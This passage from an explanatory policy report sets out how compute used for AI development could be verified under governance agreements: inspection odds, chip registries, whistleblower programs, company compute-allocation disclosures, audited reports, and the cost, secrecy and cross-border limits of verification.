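chance of reaching at least one = 1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites from N. With 500 sites, 5 of them undeclared and 100 inspections, the chance is about 67 percent. Raising it to 95 percent would take 225 inspections. Three years of 100 inspections each, with a new random draw every year, would raise it to about 97 percent if the owners didn't move their chips.

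Inspectors may visit a site and fail to recognize undeclared compute there. If they identify it in 80 percent of the inspected sites that contain it, the 67 percent falls to 58 percent. The owner of a single undeclared site is also less likely to be caught than at least one member of a group. That owner faces a 20 percent chance of inspection each year, so a fine would have to exceed five times the yearly gain from hiding to make hiding unprofitable.

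The method depends most on the number of sites to search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. With 1,325 candidates, 100 inspections would have about a one-in-three chance of reaching at least one of five undeclared sites. With 20,000, the chance would be 2.5 percent. Inspectors would never reach a building that isn't on the list of candidates.

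Inspectors can improve these odds by using estimates to choose which sites to visit. In the example with 500 sites, suppose analysts flag 100 as suspicious, perhaps because their power use doesn't match their declared purpose. The table gives the chance of reaching at least one undeclared site with 100 inspections.

| How inspectors choose | Four of the five undeclared sites are flagged | None is flagged |
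|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the flags | 67% | 67% |
| 50 flagged sites and 50 others | 95% | 49% |
| 80 flagged sites and 20 others | over 99% | 23% |

Inspecting flagged owners works very well until owners learn what triggers the flags. Splitting inspections evenly between flagged and randomly chosen owners loses little when the flags are good and keeps about a 50 percent chance of detection when they are useless. A regulator would therefore be wise to keep a large random share, which is also the only way to learn whether the flags work.

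### Chip registries

A chip registry would record who made each AI chip, who bought it and where it is now. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, because very few companies make the chips and developers may soon be able to spread one training run across many scattered sites.

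Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to keep track of chips after they leave the factory. Inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in declared data centers and installing cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology, but owners have to let the inspectors in. Alternatively, new chips could include a feature that reveals their rough location from how long they take to reply to servers around the world. Nobody would have to enter the building, but each chip would need a secret key to identify it, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

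A registry that began in 2027 would not automatically include chips already in use. If the world's stock of compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, these older chips would make up 38 percent of it after one year, 15 percent after two and 6 percent after three. Koopmanschap and Barten note that once all new chips enter a monitored system, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, at the start.

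Even a good registry would lose track of some chips. Losing track of only 0.5 percent of the world total would be a great improvement on today's residual of 22 percent, but with a stock of 50 million H100e, it would still leave 250,000 H100e unaccounted for, enough for nearly eight 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP. The registry's operators would need to investigate the missing chips individually, starting with any that went missing together.

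### Whistleblowers

People who work at a hidden site know about it however well its owner disguises the building. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use. But they are unsure how well these programs would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

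The chance that an insider will expose a site depends heavily on how many insiders there are. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting in a given year, a site with 100 insiders would have a 63 percent chance of exposure that year, and one with 10 would have a 10 percent chance. Smaller sites are therefore harder to expose this way, and they are also harder to see from above. Insiders are probably not independent, however, because an owner can select staff for loyalty and a government can threaten them all.

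Scher suggests paying for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers in countries that might punish them, and to their families.

### Company reports on how they use compute

Even a complete count of chips would not show how developers use them. In September 2026 Anthropic published a breakdown of its compute use as one of three measures of how fast AI is developing. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), safety research took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July.

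News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 describes it as the share of AI-conducted research that goes to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven work. These conflicting readings of the same disclosure are a good reason to adopt standard definitions.

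Anthropic considers the 6 percent figure conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, and compute for the classifiers that screen Claude's use for safety problems. Anthropic also says safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model, so the percentage doesn't measure overall effort.

Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, but outsiders had not yet verified Anthropic's compute figures. The figures cover one week, and they are percentages given without a total, so they can't be converted into a number of chips. Anthropic treats the measures as prototypes and says that comparing developers would require common methods and independent checks. It plans to give outside evaluators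 access to its internal data.

A stock market filing is a stronger source, because investors can sue over false statements in it. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it paid for research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers. Over those six months, $8.9 billion would pay for an average of about 1.0 million H100e at $2 per H100-hour, or 1.4 million at $1.50. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million for the end of 2025 falls within that range. The filing therefore supports the estimate without narrowing it much, since Anthropic's average price remains unknown.

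### Audited allocation reports

In November 2026 Dean and Larsen proposed that developers regularly publish such breakdowns and have independent auditors check them. A company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. It would convert the chip-hours to a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs by purpose. It might then publish each purpose's share of the total every two weeks, along with its methods and an estimated error rate.

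Dean and Larsen illustrate this with an invented company, before and after it agrees to slow down:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research to make models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

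A company that had promised to slow down might relabel capabilities research as safety research. To discourage this, each report would describe about 30 projects from the "other research" category, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If mislabeled projects used 10 percent of that category's compute, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them 96 percent of the time. If they used 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent for one report and 91 percent over four reports. This works only if readers can recognize a mislabeled project from its description.

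Dean and Larsen want the reports to carry legal consequences. They would first include the reports in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them into financial filings or a dedicated regulation. They expect this would also lead boards and chief executives to check the figures more carefully before signing.

They concede that the basic version would not withstand a determined effort to cheat, but claim that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. That figure is a projection for a system that has not been built, and they describe themselves as "not very confident in any given detail".

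Whether an error of 6 percent is small enough depends on the rule. Dean and Larsen suggest capping capabilities research at 15 percent of a company's compute. They roughly estimate that this would delay a period of very rapid AI self-improvement by a year. If the error is 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company measured at the cap could really be using as much as 21 percent. That is well above the cap but far below the 66 percent in their first example, so the audit would still show that the company had slowed down.

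It would be much less useful for ruling out a single forbidden training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has 1.74 million H100e, and 6 percent of that is about 104,000 H100e, enough for three 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP.

Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) argues that audited reports are necessary even for rules that don't mention compute, such as a required delay before a company uses a new model internally. A company could break almost any such rule by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. This is a good reason to want complete logs, but an auditor who sees only the logs can't tell whether they are complete.

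Outside estimates can help auditors check whether a company's logs are complete. If OpenAI's logs for the end of 2025 had accounted for only 1 million H100e, the total would have been below 1.25 million, the low end of Epoch AI's interval. That gap would give an auditor reason to ask for electricity bills and cloud contracts, though it wouldn't prove that the company had left anything out.

### What verification studies say about undeclared compute

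Baker and colleagues separate two kinds of undeclared compute. A company may run unreported jobs in a data center that inspectors know about, or it may have a data center they don't know about.

For known data centers, Scher and Thiergart recommend compute accounting. The operator records what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of the record as they can, and the operator has to show that too few unverified chip-days remain for a violation. A site with 50,000 H100e has 4.5 million chip-days in 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 2.9 million of them, so inspectors could rule it out after verifying a little over a third of the site's use. They would have to verify about 94 percent to rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP.

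Inspectors could verify a job by running part of it again in a data center that both sides trust, but no such data center exists yet. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. A limit could leave enough speed to answer users' questions but not enough to train a large model. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access to the site.

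Hidden data centers are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals cover them less than declared ones. In their analysis, if the compute needed for a violation fell, monitoring known chips and tracking new ones would still work, but finding hidden sites would become infeasible. They conclude that without a way to find these sites, inspectors would see "only the compute that actors choose to show". Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements to stronger methods. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as eight H100e.

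Most technical tools for verification are not ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority needed years of development, though inspectors with physical access could often do the same job. A year later, Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around chip-based methods until researchers made substantial progress. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who relied heavily on AI, suggests in his December overview, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, that this hasn't changed. He writes that an agreement to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

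Inspections have better precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. But Scher notes that no member has ever used this power, so the convention is weak evidence that governments would use a similar power for AI.

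### Costs, secrets and borders

For the largest developers, money is probably not the main obstacle to audited reports. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used $400,000 worth of AI computing. That is about 0.3 percent of the $140 million that a 10^26 FLOP run would cost at $2 per H100-hour. But OpenAI paid for the computing, and an investigator who depends on AI companies for support may find it harder to criticize them. California has passed a bill, SB 813, that would certify independent verifiers by 2028, but certification alone would not settle who pays them.

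Audits would burden smaller developers more, which is one reason to apply them only above a threshold. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Better training methods will make that limit harder to defend, since 3,200 H100e can already complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in 90 days.

Companies also have legitimate secrets to protect. A breakdown published every two weeks could show competitors when a developer had started a large training run, and the underlying logs would describe its code and data. An auditor could see the full logs while the public saw only broad shares, perhaps after a delay. The EU already takes a similar approach to training compute, which providers report to the AI Office in confidence. The public would have to trust the auditor, much as investors trust the auditors of company accounts.

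Security is a more serious concern than embarrassment or lost sales. A registry of chip locations would be valuable to thieves, saboteurs and hostile governments, and every inspector with access to a data center is another person who might leak a model. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also concentrate power in whoever controls it, especially if the devices used for verification can also switch chips off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

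Legal powers also stop at borders. A regulator in California can demand records from a developer that does business there, but it can't send inspectors into a data center in Malaysia without Malaysia's agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such legal and political barriers out of their analysis and acknowledge that these may limit enforcement before technical limits do. If a government refuses inspectors, other countries would have to rely on estimates from chip sales, satellite images and intelligence, however strict their own reporting rules were.
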